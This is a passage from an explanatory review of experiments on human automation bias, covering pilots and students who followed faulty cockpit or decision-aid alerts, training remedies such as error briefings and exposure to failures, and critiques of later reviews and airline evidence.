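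False memories may also prevent pilots from learning from a mistake. A pilot who remembers a bell or a warning light will think that he followed his own rule and was unlucky, so he has no reason to check more carefully next time. Training that asks pilots to reflect on past errors would need a recording of the flight, because many of those who most need the lesson will not remember making the error.

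### Pilots who felt accountable

The accountability instruction had no significant effect. But when the researchers regrouped the pilots by how accountable they said they felt, those who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, as Mosier and colleagues had already reported in their 1996 summary.

As with the students, this is only a correlation, because the researchers grouped the pilots by their questionnaire answers. The comparison was also post hoc, made after the planned one had failed. A questionnaire offers many ways to divide a group of pilots, and even if none of 20 questions had any real connection with errors, one would be expected to show a significant difference by chance.

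The assigned instruction is a partial test of whether feeling accountable prevents errors. If feeling accountable does prevent errors, and the instruction made pilots feel more accountable, then pilots who received it should have made fewer errors. They did not make significantly fewer. The instruction may not have changed how accountable the pilots felt, or feeling accountable may not prevent errors. Both effects may also be real, and the experiment may have been too small to detect them in combination. The correlation does not show which explanation is correct.

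Every pilot shut down the engine in response to the false fire alert, including those who felt most accountable and checked the automation most. Any difference in errors behind the correlation must therefore have come from the three unannounced failures.

### The crew experiment of 2001

*Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell, 2001) reports the second experiment, which put professional crews, 48 glass-cockpit pilots in all, in the simulator. An airliner normally has two pilots, and airlines expect each to catch the other's mistakes. The experiment tested two remedies similar to those in the student briefing experiment: explicit training about automation bias and a display prompt to verify automated information. Skitka had told Aviation Today that pointing out potential errors during training was the most immediate action anyone could take, and this experiment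 tried it with professional pilots, the group she had in mind.

The crews flew a control flight as well as the experimental ones, and they met failures of differing importance, again including a false engine fire. The researchers found no effect of the training or the prompts, but the abstract doesn't give error rates for each group, so it is unclear whether the trained crews did slightly better, slightly worse or the same. False memories of confirming signs also reappeared, even though each pilot sat beside a colleague who had watched the same displays and might have been expected to object.

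Accounts of the experiment disagree on whether some of the 48 pilots flew alone for comparison, partly because the abstract describes automation bias as persisting in crews compared with solo performers. The study's purpose, as given in the abstract, was to find out whether the error rates already found among single pilots and student teams would hold for professional crews. The solo performers were therefore probably the pilots of the 1998 experiment, and all 48 of the new pilots flew in pairs, making 24 crews. The confusion may also come from the parallel student experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which included both people working alone and pairs.

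If the solo pilots did come from the earlier experiment, the comparison between crews and single pilots is fairly weak, because the researchers did not randomly assign pilots to fly alone or together and the two experiments may have differed in other ways. Still, the bias persisted in crews, which suggests that two pilots watching the same automation do not check it independently. If they did, and each alone would miss 55% of failures, both would miss the same failure only about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55). Each may be relying on the automation, on the other pilot or on both.

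### The power of the pilot experiment

The null result for training does not prove that training fails to work on professionals, because the experiment had few crews. The two pilots in a crew share one flight and one set of errors, so the 48 pilots produced only 24 separate results. If the researchers divided the crews equally among three groups, as they had divided the students among three instructions, each group had eight crews.

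The smallest difference that two such groups could reliably detect follows from three quantities, all measured in standard deviations of the crews' scores:

1. **The uncertainty in the comparison.** The standard error of the difference between two averages of eight scores is √(1/8 + 1/8), or 0.5.
2. **The threshold for significance.** With 16 crews in the comparison, a difference has to be about 2.14 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level. This is 2.14 × 0.5, or 1.07.
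3. **An allowance for bad luck.** If the true difference were exactly 1.07, the observed one would fall short of the threshold about half the time. For an 80% chance of exceeding it, the true difference has to be larger by about 0.87 standard errors, or 0.43.

Adding the last two gives 1.5 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. The students improved by about 0.7 of a standard deviation after the error briefing. If the training had worked equally well on pilots, an experiment with eight crews in each group would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the effect. For an 80% chance, it would have needed about 35 crews in each group, or some 210 pilots in total.

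In the false engine fire, each crew could either shut the engine down or leave it running. If all eight untrained crews had shut it down, at least five of the eight trained crews would have had to leave it running for the difference to be significant on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. Training that persuaded half of the crews to leave the engine running would have been a great success, but its effect would not have been statistically significant.

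The conclusion hardly depends on whether some pilots flew alone. Even if all 48 had flown alone, with 16 in each group, the experiment would have reliably detected only differences of about one standard deviation or more. The researchers could have detected somewhat smaller differences by adjusting for each crew's performance on the control flight, which removes some of the variation between crews. With a strong correlation of 0.7 between the control flight and the later ones, the detectable difference would fall from 1.5 to about 1.1 standard deviations, still more than the students' improvement.

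The experiment also does not show that pilots respond to training less than students do. A significant result in one group and a null result in another are not enough to establish a difference between the groups. Establishing one requires a direct test. With so few crews, even if the trained and untrained pilots had made the same average number of errors, their result would not differ significantly from the students' improvement of 0.7 standard deviations. The 95% interval for the effect of training would run from about 1.07 standard deviations better to 1.07 worse, which includes the students' result.

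If the training had eliminated nearly all errors, the experiment would probably have detected it even with eight crews in each group, so the null result makes that large an effect unlikely. An airline therefore has reason to doubt that a briefing alone would solve the problem, but it has no good evidence on whether a briefing would prevent a quarter of the errors or none.

### Event importance and the control flight

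The importance of the event and how well a crew had performed on the control flight predicted their errors better than training or prompts did.

The effect of importance suggests that pilots keep monitoring when they have automation, but give more attention to the places where a failure would matter most. A wrong altitude can put an aircraft in the path of another, while a wrong frequency usually causes a short delay and a second call. Some of the missed failures may therefore reflect a sensible choice about where to look. An overall error rate counts every omission equally, so it exaggerates the danger if the misses are mostly trivial. The false engine fire is a serious exception, because pilots made an error on one of the most important events possible. Importance may help people notice a failure but also make them quicker to obey an urgent alert.

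The control flight predicted later errors, presumably because some crews consistently monitor more carefully than others. Skitka suggested to Aviation Today that some people may be innately more vigilant, and called this a subject for further research. The crew result fits her suggestion, but it also fits differences in airline procedures, recent flying, tiredness on the day or how well the two pilots worked together. Aviation Today argues that pilots who switch off the automation to practise flying by hand are probably also better at monitoring it. Neither experiment tested this, and even if such pilots do monitor better, they may already have been more careful than others before they started practising.

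Crews differ in many ways that have built up over years, and a short briefing is unlikely to outweigh them. Training could still lower every crew's errors by a useful amount while explaining little of the difference between the best crews and the worst. The finding suggests that researchers should measure how well people monitor before training them. Otherwise, a few naturally careful crews in one group could hide or imitate an effect of training.

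### Pilots and students compared

If the training really did help students more than pilots, there could be several reasons, because the experiments differed in almost every respect. The following table compares the students' task with the pilots' flights in the 1998 experiment.

| | Students on W/PANES | Pilots in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Short practice runs | Professional flying in glass cockpits |
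| Information against which to check the aid | Gauges and a map, always accurate | Other cockpit indications, with no such guarantee |
| Failures that the aid did not announce | 6 | 3 |
| Wrong directives or false alerts | 6 | 1 |

Expertise could make pilots either less or more prone to automation bias. Pilots know more about what might go wrong, but they have also seen the automation work correctly on many flights. A student who is new to the decision aid hears within minutes that it makes mistakes, while a pilot has to weigh the same warning against years of alerts that were nearly always right. Aviation Today points out that instructors have always told new pilots to trust their instruments and now teach them to trust the computer as well. An EICAS display is both an instrument and a computer, so a pilot who doubts it is going against two habits.

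Professional training also makes the comparison group harder to interpret. Students who receive no briefing have probably never thought about automation bias, but pilots who receive none have still learned to cross-check instruments and may have heard many warnings about relying on automation. The experiment with crews therefore compared pilots who had some training with pilots who had slightly more, which alone would make the effect smaller, even if training in general works well on pilots.

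The simulator's realism made the right answer less clear. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right, so checking them gave a definite answer. A pilot who saw a fire alert but normal readings elsewhere had no such rule and had to decide which to believe, at the risk of ignoring a real fire. An instruction to check the other readings would not have covered what to do when they contradicted the alert.

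The number of chances to make an error affected both what people could learn and what the researchers could measure. Students met 12 failures in a session, and someone who caught an early one could become more suspicious of the aid. The pilots in 1998 met four failures, only one of them a false alert, so a pilot who discovered that an alert could be false had no second one to resist. With one false alert per flight, a pilot's score for commission errors could only be zero or one, whereas the students' scores ran from zero to six, which allowed the researchers to detect a partial improvement.

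The strength of the instruction is the hardest of these differences to judge. An instruction that is strong for a student, who has little other guidance, can be weak for a pilot with established procedures. The researchers reminded all the pilots of the five fire indicators. This reminder came close to an instruction to verify, yet every pilot still shut down the engine. Because there was no comparison group without the reminder, the experiment can't show whether it made any difference.

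Researchers could separate these explanations by having pilots perform the W/PANES task with the same three instructions the students received. If the error briefing helped the pilots as much as it had helped the students, the simulator's realism or its small number of failures would be the more likely reason for the earlier null result. If it did not, the pilots' expertise would be more likely. Pilots could complete the desktop task in an hour or two without a cockpit simulator or a partner, so researchers could test many more than eight in each group.

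## Experiments with practice, attention training and exposure to failures

The pilots who shut down a healthy engine already knew that they should look for confirming signs, so telling them again was unlikely to help. Other researchers trained people by having them do the task. Extra practice and exercises in dividing attention helped little. Exposing trainees to the aid's errors before they had to rely on it worked better, but mostly against the kind of error they had already seen.

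### Practice and divided attention

In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated monitor handled engine faults. Occasionally the monitor failed to handle a fault, and the person flying had to notice it from the gauges. People whose monitor was equally reliable throughout caught 33% of its failures, while those whose monitor varied in reliability during the session caught 82%.

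People who work with an aid whose reliability is constant form an expectation early and have little reason to revise it, but they keep monitoring an aid whose reliability varies. An airline could hardly apply this finding directly, because it would have to deliberately make its engine monitors less reliable, but it could let trainees experience automation failures in a simulator.

Inexperience might also explain the low detection rate, because someone struggling to fly has little attention to spare for the engine. Singh, Sharma and Parasuraman tested this in 2001 by giving participants up to 60 minutes of practice, but the participants caught no more failures. An hour is very little compared with a pilot's career, but it is six times the practice Skitka's students had in the baseline experiment.

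Metzger and colleagues (2000) trained people to shift priority between the tasks, so that they practiced moving their attention instead of leaving it on the most demanding one. The difference was in the expected direction but too small to distinguish from chance. The idea may still be sound, since the error briefing told students to keep scanning the gauges but gave them no practice doing so while another task competed for their attention.

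### A simulated life-support system

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran the main experiments on failure exposure, using AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems control oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other cabin conditions, and they run by themselves until a valve leaks or a sensor fails. A decision aid then raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and lists the steps for dealing with it. The operator chooses a repair from a menu, and the repair takes 60 seconds. A repair based on a wrong diagnosis leaves the fault in place. Meanwhile, the operator has to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appears.

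Airline crews also supervise systems that mostly run themselves. An alarm that never sounds resembles the wrongly loaded altitude in the pilot experiments, and a wrong diagnosis resembles the false engine fire. The comparison is limited because the participants were engineering students and the readings contradicted a wrong diagnosis more clearly than cockpit instruments often do. But the students spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults without the aid, so they knew the system far better than Skitka's students knew theirs.

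AutoCAMS also lets researchers measure verification directly. It hides the tank levels, flow rates and graphs until the operator clicks on one, which then stays visible for ten seconds. For each fault, the researchers listed the readings needed to confirm the diagnosis, then calculated the share of these that the operator opened between acknowledging the alarm and ordering the repair. An operator who opened three of four necessary readings would score 0.75. For periods when the aid had given no diagnosis, the researchers counted how many readings per minute the operator opened in the two minutes before a fault.

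A click shows only that a reading was on the screen, and some people opened everything they needed and still followed a wrong diagnosis. The score also depends on which readings the researchers count. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, separated merely useful readings from strictly necessary ones. Their participants gradually stopped opening the useful ones but went on opening more than 90% of the necessary ones. People who seem to be growing complacent may therefore be learning which readings they can safely skip.

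### Missed alarms in training

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing missed alarms in training would better prepare people for later ones. They recruited 24 students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check the system. Half then trained with an aid that handled all ten practice faults correctly, while the other half used one that gave no alarm for two of the ten. Students recorded the faults they found, and the experimenter gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit so that they would know about the failures.

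The test followed on the same day, lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth, misdiagnosed the fourteenth and handled the others correctly.

| Measure | Warned only | Warned and met two missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.43 | 19.06 |
| Students who missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Students who missed the second unannounced fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
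| Share of relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Exposure to failures reduced omission errors, which the error briefing had not detectably done for Skitka's students. The increase in checking was only just significant, with an F of 4.37 where about 4.32 was needed, but the difference at the first unannounced fault was large. The percentages for the warned group correspond to 8 of 10 students in the first comparison and 2 of 9 in the second, although an even split would have put 12 students in that group. Bahner and colleagues do not explain why some students are missing. Even if both students missing from the first comparison had noticed the fault, chance would produce a difference that large only about 4% of the time.

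By the second unannounced fault, the warned students had almost caught up. One failure during the test had apparently taught them what the others had learned in training. This fits a wider idea in automation research that people miss an aid's first failure most often and are more alert afterwards. Failure exposure lets people meet that first failure in practice, where missing it does no harm. The benefit may look brief in an experiment with several failures, but an operator whose aid is very reliable may meet only one serious failure in years and may not get a second chance to catch one.

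Before the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, every student had faced two missed alarms in the test, and about half had faced two more in training. Even so, 17 of the 23 followed the wrong diagnosis, split almost equally between the groups. They seem to have concluded that the aid's alarms were unreliable but its diagnoses could be trusted, which was reasonable given what they had seen up to then.

Because the groups were so small, their equal error rates are weak evidence that exposure made no difference to commission errors. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 36 percentage points fewer errors to roughly 36 points more. The null result is more believable because the trained students also scored no higher on how thoroughly they checked diagnoses.

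Those scores did differ between the students who caught the wrong diagnosis and those who followed it. Over the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, the first group opened 89% of the relevant readings and the second opened 49%. Thorough checking probably helped, although those who checked more may also have been more careful or skilled in other ways.

### Wrong diagnoses in training

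Bahner and Manzey ran the companion experiment with Hüper, using the same design and again 24 participants, but the two failures in training were wrong diagnoses. They reported that these trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but did not look at the system any more often while the aid was silent. Across the two experiments, experiencing one kind of failure, whether wrong diagnoses or missed alarms, made trainees check more for that kind but not for the other.

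The evidence that the extra checking prevented commission errors is much weaker. Manzey and colleagues give the error rate in this experiment as 21%, which is five people out of 24. If each group had 12 members, the difference would have been significant only if the trained group made no errors and the warned group made all five. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, compared with about 32% for a split of four errors in the warned group and one in the trained group. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that exposure made people check more, but it was too small to establish whether they made fewer errors.

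Participants in both conditions were also warned that the aid could fail. Neither of the 2008 Berlin experiments included a group that experienced failures without a warning, or a group that had neither. The comparison therefore shows what experience adds to a warning, but not whether the warning had any effect or whether experience alone would work as well.

### One early failure and how long its effect lasted

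A larger experiment in 2010 came closer to answering the question about errors. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 engineering students on a newer version of AutoCAMS. They told all the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and to always cross-check its diagnoses. The aid got the first diagnosis of the session wrong for half the students, while the others met no failure until the end. This was not strictly training, since the early failure came during the session itself, but it tests the same principle.

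The session ended with another wrong diagnosis, after either 5 or 20 correct ones. The shorter version lasted about half an hour and the longer one about two hours. Each of the four groups had 22 students.

| | Followed the final wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | Followed it after 20 correct ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
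| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

This is the best evidence that experience of failure reduces commission errors themselves, but it is not overwhelming. The probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large is about 2% on the test that Reichenbach and colleagues used, and just under 5% on the more cautious Fisher's exact test. Manzey and colleagues appear to describe the same 88 students in the second experiment of their 2012 article, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

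The early failure had a lasting effect on checking. In the two-hour groups, students who had experienced it opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to confirm the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and this difference did not shrink during the session. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure but returned to its original level after about 20 correct diagnoses. People who say they trust an aid again may therefore still be checking it, so a questionnaire about trust would be a poor way to find out whether training had worn off.

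Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that the students' checking persisted and kept the risk of errors down. Their figures support the first claim better than the second. Nearly all the reduction in errors came from the half-hour groups, where six students who had not experienced an early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, and none who had experienced one did. In the two-hour groups, three students without an early failure followed it, as did two with one. With so few errors, a difference of one student cannot show whether the protection lasted or faded.

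Slightly fewer students followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after 5, though the difference was well within chance. This was also unexpected, because more should have followed it if a run of successes makes people careless. A two-hour session may be too short for carelessness to develop, or students who meant to cross-check may have become better at it with practice.

The error rates also differ so much between experiments that comparing them directly would be unwise. Among students who had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis, about three in four followed one in the missed-alarm experiment, but only one in five did in the 2010 experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues. The 2010 experiment included only students who had passed a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults without the aid, which may have removed those least able to recognise a wrong diagnosis. If so, selecting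 and training people for skill at the underlying task might matter at least as much as showing them failures, but nobody assigned students to different levels of skill in these experiments.

### A test one week later

All the Berlin tests took place within hours of the failures. A later experiment, on a similar process-control simulation, tested participants a week after training. The 45 participants trained for three and a half hours with one of three aids. One aid worked perfectly, another detected faults but diagnosed them wrongly, and the third failed to detect some faults. Everyone's three-hour test included both a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis.

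The people who had trained with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the aid gave them a wrong diagnosis, which agrees with the missed-alarm experiment in Berlin. Training for hours with an aid that misses some faults but correctly diagnoses all those it finds may teach people to watch for missed faults and trust the diagnoses. Exposure to one kind of failure might therefore leave people less wary of another kind than if they had seen no failures at all. The experiment does not prove this, because people may have followed the wrong diagnosis for other reasons, but course designers should take the risk seriously.

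Training had also given the three groups different levels of trust in the aid, but these differences disappeared during the test. Three hours of new experience seem to have outweighed what people remembered from the week before. Across the groups, wrong diagnoses caused many more errors than missed faults, as in Skitka's baseline experiment.

Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of every function an aid performs. For a system that raises alarms and diagnoses faults, this means practising with at least missed alarms and wrong diagnoses. This advice is harder to follow when an aid has many functions, or when its designers don't know all the ways it can fail.

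### Pilots and unfamiliar failures

Training might apply to a wider range of failures if it taught people how to investigate a failure instead of which failures to expect. van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions*, tested this with 45 Dutch general aviation pilots in a moving flight simulator. All were qualified to fly on instruments. The researchers excluded pilots licensed to fly a specific airliner or similar type because those pilots already had a lot of experience with automation.

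Every pilot received two hours of training that included five failures of the autopilot or of the sensors and motors it depends on. The groups differed in how they met these failures:

- The control group heard beforehand what would go wrong and how to respond.
- The unguided group had to work out the problem alone.
- The guided group also had to work it out, but received two hints. One narrowed down the possible causes and the other the possible solutions.

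All the pilots then learned the answer and flew the same situation again, so everyone practised the correct response.

In the test that followed, the guided pilots diagnosed 74.3% of the failures correctly, compared with 51.4% for the unguided group and 48.6% for the control group. With 15 pilots in each group, the guided group's advantage over the control group was plausibly between about 12 and 39 percentage points. Two of the six test flights repeated a failure from training, and the other four had a new one. The pilots diagnosed new failures about as well as familiar ones, although they found the new ones more surprising and more tiring.

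This is the most encouraging evidence that training can help pilots handle failures it did not include. The guided and control groups had the same median score, 7 out of 10, on a multiple-choice test about the autopilot, so knowing more facts does not explain why the guided pilots did better.

However, the experiment does not quite test a remedy for automation bias. Each test flight contained a failure, and the researchers asked the pilots after each flight what had gone wrong. Pilots would soon have expected trouble, whereas automation bias is most dangerous when people expect none. They also had to work out why a system was malfunctioning, rather than decide whether to follow advice that looked sensible. All three groups met failures in training, so the experiment compares ways of presenting failures but cannot show how much better any of them is than no exposure. Van Leeuwen and colleagues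 tested the pilots straight after training, and they note that the long-term effects would matter most in practice.

### Whether trainees rejected correct advice

Exposing people to failures would do more harm than good if it taught them to distrust everything the aid produced, since Skitka's students did better with a fallible aid than without one. The Berlin papers from 2008 and 2010 report how many people followed wrong diagnoses but not how many rejected correct ones, so they cannot show whether exposure produced calibrated reliance.

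There are some signs that exposure to failures did not produce blanket distrust of the aid. Students who had experienced missed alarms still treated its diagnoses much as the other students did. In the 2010 experiment, those who had experienced an early failure opened nearly all the readings they needed to check whether a diagnosis was correct, which they would have had no reason to do if they had already decided to reject the aid's advice. The extra checking did not take significantly longer, though a more crowded display or a less familiar system could add much more time.

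Van Leeuwen and colleagues come closest to measuring unnecessary rejection. In two of their test flights, the autopilot responded to the failure by switching to the best mode still available, so the pilot didn't need to change anything. Even so, 11 of the 15 unguided pilots changed the mode, compared with 6 of the 15 guided pilots and 7 of the 15 in the control group. Differences this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, and a pilot may try another mode out of curiosity rather than distrust. But if the pattern is real, leaving people to discover failures without help may make them interfere with automation that is working properly, and a couple of well-timed hints may be enough to prevent this.

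## What reviews concluded and what airline flying adds

Most readers know these experiments only through reviews. Reviewers have disagreed about whether training works against automation bias, although for briefings they have had little more than two experiments to go on, one with students and one with airline crews, both run by the same research group. Evidence from real airline flying does little to settle the disagreement because it mostly concerns other questions.

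### The claim that training cannot prevent automation bias

In an influential review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey wrote that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They cited the 2001 experiment with airline crews, which found no effect of training, but did not report that the error briefing had reduced students' commission errors by about a third.

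Their wording is defensible, since briefed students still followed 43% of the wrong directives. The briefing reduced errors but did not prevent them all. The difference matters to an engineer deciding whether a warning can make an unreliable alerting system safe, because one missed failure may cause an accident.

The briefing prevented errors in the ordinary sense that seat belts prevent deaths, which doesn't mean all of them. Someone who read only the review's abstract would probably conclude that no instruction had ever reduced automation bias, and might drop an inexpensive briefing that could have stopped some commission errors. They might also take the crew experiment as proof that training does nothing for professionals, though the experiment was far too small to show that.

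The claim is also hard to reconcile with the missed-alarm experiment Manzey had published two years earlier with Bahner and Elepfandt, in which experiencing missed alarms during training reduced omission errors. The two are consistent if those errors are classed as complacency instead of automation bias, but they can be both. Whether training "works against automation bias" therefore depends partly on how a reviewer labels the same error.

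### Goddard's systematic review

Goddard (2012) systematically reviewed the evidence, with a focus on healthcare, in *Automation bias and prescribing decision support*, a doctoral thesis at City University London. Systematic reviewers search databases by fixed rules, which should make it harder to overlook an inconvenient result. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) published the review in a medical informatics journal.

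Goddard writes that training may help people recognise an aid's errors, particularly commission errors. She cites one reference for this, and cites it again for the benefits of accountability. Skitka's group published its accountability and briefing experiments separately, so it is unclear which publication she is relying on. Her only evidence against training is the crew experiment, whose result she takes from Parasuraman and Manzey's review.

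She also finds that training reduces complacency more clearly than it reduces automation bias, and cites three studies. This fits the Berlin experiments, where people who had experienced missed alarms monitored more but still followed a wrong diagnosis.

Goddard's conclusion drops her earlier doubt and states that training in the use of decision support improves appropriate reliance. Neither briefing experiment can support that claim, because the crews showed no improvement and Skitka did not report how often briefed students accepted correct advice.

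Goddard makes a more serious mistake about the pilots, giving an omission rate of 55% and a commission rate of 0% for an aviation experiment by Mosier and colleagues. The 55% matches the experiment in which pilots flew alone, but every pilot in that experiment shut down the engine after the false fire alert, so the commission rate was 100%. The 0% is the share who left the engine running, and the two figures may have been swapped. Anyone relying on the thesis would think that professional pilots never follow wrong directives and that only novices need training against them.

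The review's most precise figure comes from four healthcare experiments that Goddard pooled. They compared people who received wrong computer advice with people who received none. Those with the advice made the corresponding error in 54% of cases, compared with 42% for the others, and the pooled estimate was a 26% increase in risk (95% interval 11% to 44%). This is good evidence that wrong advice misleads clinicians, but none of the experiments tested training or any other remedy.

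### Lyell and Coiera on the difficulty of checking

David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2017 review focused on the tasks people were doing. According to Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, the review found that people are more likely to trust an aid too much when its output is harder to verify. Automation bias also appeared when people had only one task, so competing demands on attention could not be the only cause.

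In the W/PANES experiments, students could check the automation with one glance at a gauge that was always right. If the difficulty of checking matters as much as Lyell and Coiera suggest, the same briefing would probably achieve less where a check takes ten minutes and leaves the answer uncertain. No experiment has yet tested this by giving the same briefing to people whose tasks differ only in how hard the output is to check.

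In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi, Coiera and colleagues wrote that the interventions tested so far, including those concerned with verification, had had little success. "Little success" describes the briefing experiments more fairly than "cannot be prevented", since it leaves room for a modest effect in students.

*Check the box!*, the 2023 hiring study, describes the same student experiment even more favorably in its literature section. It reports that participants who learned about automation bias and were told they should verify the system performed better than the control group. They did make fewer commission errors, but the summary leaves out that the experiment found no detectable effect on omissions.

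### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They included only studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, which excluded the earlier experiments with students and pilots. Their evidence is therefore independent of those experiments, but it cannot confirm or overturn their findings.

Few of the 35 studies tried to change what users knew before they started. The closest to an error briefing is *Check the box!*, in which a warning about the system's errors made people examine its output more thoroughly. Three others bear on training less directly:

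- Dikmen and Burns (2022) gave non-experts knowledge of the subject they were deciding about, and they relied less on the AI system's incorrect predictions.
- Tatasciore and Loft (2025) gave people feedback meant to bring their trust into line with the system's reliability, and it did not help.
- Nourani and colleagues (2022) varied whether users met a system's strengths or its weaknesses first. Those who met the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what the system could do.

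The Berlin experiments showed that early failures made people check more, but did not establish whether people also undervalued good advice. Nourani and colleagues found some sign that they do. Trainers who show an aid's failures should probably also show its successes and measure whether trainees still accept correct output.

Romeo and Conti also report that among 210 nurses and physicians assessing wounds, those with training in wound care agreed less often with false AI advice. That training was not randomly assigned, and it covered wound care rather than automation bias. Like Dikmen and Burns's result, this finding suggests that people reject wrong advice more readily when they know the subject well enough to recognise the error.

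Romeo and Conti's overall conclusion focuses on user engagement. They recommend designing explanations that prompt people to verify a system's output independently, which is advice about software more than about training courses. They also use "automation bias" and "complacency" interchangeably. This simplifies a large literature but removes the distinction on which Goddard's finding about training depends.

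*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience gave some protection, but when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, compared with a fall from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers. Romeo and Conti include the same experiment, so the two reviews do not provide separate support on this point.

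There appears to be no meta-analysis of briefings against automation bias, and one would achieve little at present. It would require the size of the effect in each experiment, but the abstract of the crew experiment gives no error rates for trained and untrained crews. Entering "no significant effect" as zero would treat an unknown result as a known one. Policy writers have become more confident than the reviewers. For example, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) lists training among the ways leaders can mitigate the bias.

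### What airline pilots say they do

Airline pilots work for years with automation that nearly always functions, an experience the laboratory could not provide. Bhana (2010), in *Trust but Verify*, surveyed 273 pilots, about 4.5% of those at one major airline. All had experience in highly automated aircraft, and 76.8% had flown their current type for more than two years.

Many of the pilots described habits that closely resemble what the error briefing asked of students. They called out each change of automation mode so that the other pilot would look too. They compared the computer's arrival times and fuel figures with their own checks. One treated the automation "like a bad copilot" while it was changing modes, and another always assumed it would fail to level off at the selected altitude. This kind of suspicion was the most common theme in the comments. Many said they had developed their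 methods independently of their airline's training.

If that is right, professionals can learn careful monitoring, and they learn much of it on the job. But the survey cannot show that these habits prevent errors, because Bhana had no record of what the pilots did in flight. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine in the simulator also agreed afterwards that an alert alone was not enough.

One of Bhana's own respondents, a line check airman (a pilot who assesses other pilots on ordinary flights) with 36 years in high-performance jets, gives a reason for caution. He wrote that most of the pilots he flew with did not back up the automation with raw data, meaning the basic instrument readings. Another pilot wrote that some colleagues cross-check very well and others do not do it at all. Crews in the 2001 experiment differed in a similar way, and the differences lasted from one flight to the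 next. These are two people's impressions, but they describe other pilots' behaviour rather than their own.

The comments were also voluntary, and pilots with strong views on cross-checking were probably more likely to write them. Only 105 responses dealt with automation in general. Even a question about past briefings would not have shown whether the briefings improved monitoring, since conscientious pilots might both remember their training better and monitor more carefully.

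### Accidents and incident reports

Accidents show that the laboratory errors also occur in real flying. In February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam when a faulty altimeter signal led the automatic throttle to reduce the engines to idle. The displays showed the falling airspeed, but the three pilots in the cockpit reacted too late, and nine people died. The accident resembles an omission error in the simulator, because no alert clearly identified the real problem and the pilots had the necessary information in view.

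Accidents are also a poor measure of how often crews make such errors. According to the Dutch investigation, the same fault had appeared twice in the aircraft's previous eight landings, and those crews had dealt with it safely. Investigators learned of these successes only because the aircraft later crashed. Without a count of the failures that crews catch, nobody can calculate what share they miss or whether a briefing changes that share.

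Voluntary reports record many more events, including harmless ones. In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. But pilots can report only the errors they know about, so omission errors are especially likely to go unreported. For example, if the automation loads the wrong radio frequency and someone corrects it before anything happens, the pilot who overlooked it may never learn of the mistake.

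A briefing could make this worse by teaching pilots to recognise their own errors, because they might then report more errors even while making fewer. Reports also rely on memory, and in the simulator two-thirds of the pilots remembered signs of fire that had never appeared.

### Regulators' guidance on monitoring

The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2017 guidance on standard procedures and pilot monitoring advises airlines to define the monitoring pilot's duties and train pilots to perform them. A rule such as "both pilots confirm a new altitude aloud" specifies an action and when to take it, whereas students given the error briefing had to decide for themselves when to scan the gauges.

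This may well be a better remedy, but the guidance includes no test of it. The guidance is based on accident investigations and the judgment of experienced people. Airlines introduce such changes to all their crews, along with new procedures, simulator exercises and sometimes new aircraft. If pilots then missed fewer automation failures, an analyst could not say how much of the improvement came from explaining automation bias to them.

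No published study appears to have followed briefed pilots into airline service and compared their errors with those of unbriefed colleagues. An airline could run such a study by randomly choosing which of its bases received the briefing first. Randomly choosing individual pilots would work less well, because briefed and unbriefed pilots would fly together and learn from each other.

Such a study would need many flights. Suppose that crews normally miss half of the automation's unannounced failures but would miss only a third after a briefing. Researchers would need about 130 failures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one flight in 1,000 had such a failure, they would need about 270,000 flights, and more if crews at the same base tend to behave alike. A large airline flies that many in under a year.

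Finding the failures would be harder. A flight data recorder records the altitude the crew selected but not the one the controller assigned, so researchers would have to match its data with air traffic control records. They could put observers in the cockpit instead, but pilots who know they are being watched may monitor more carefully with or without the briefing.

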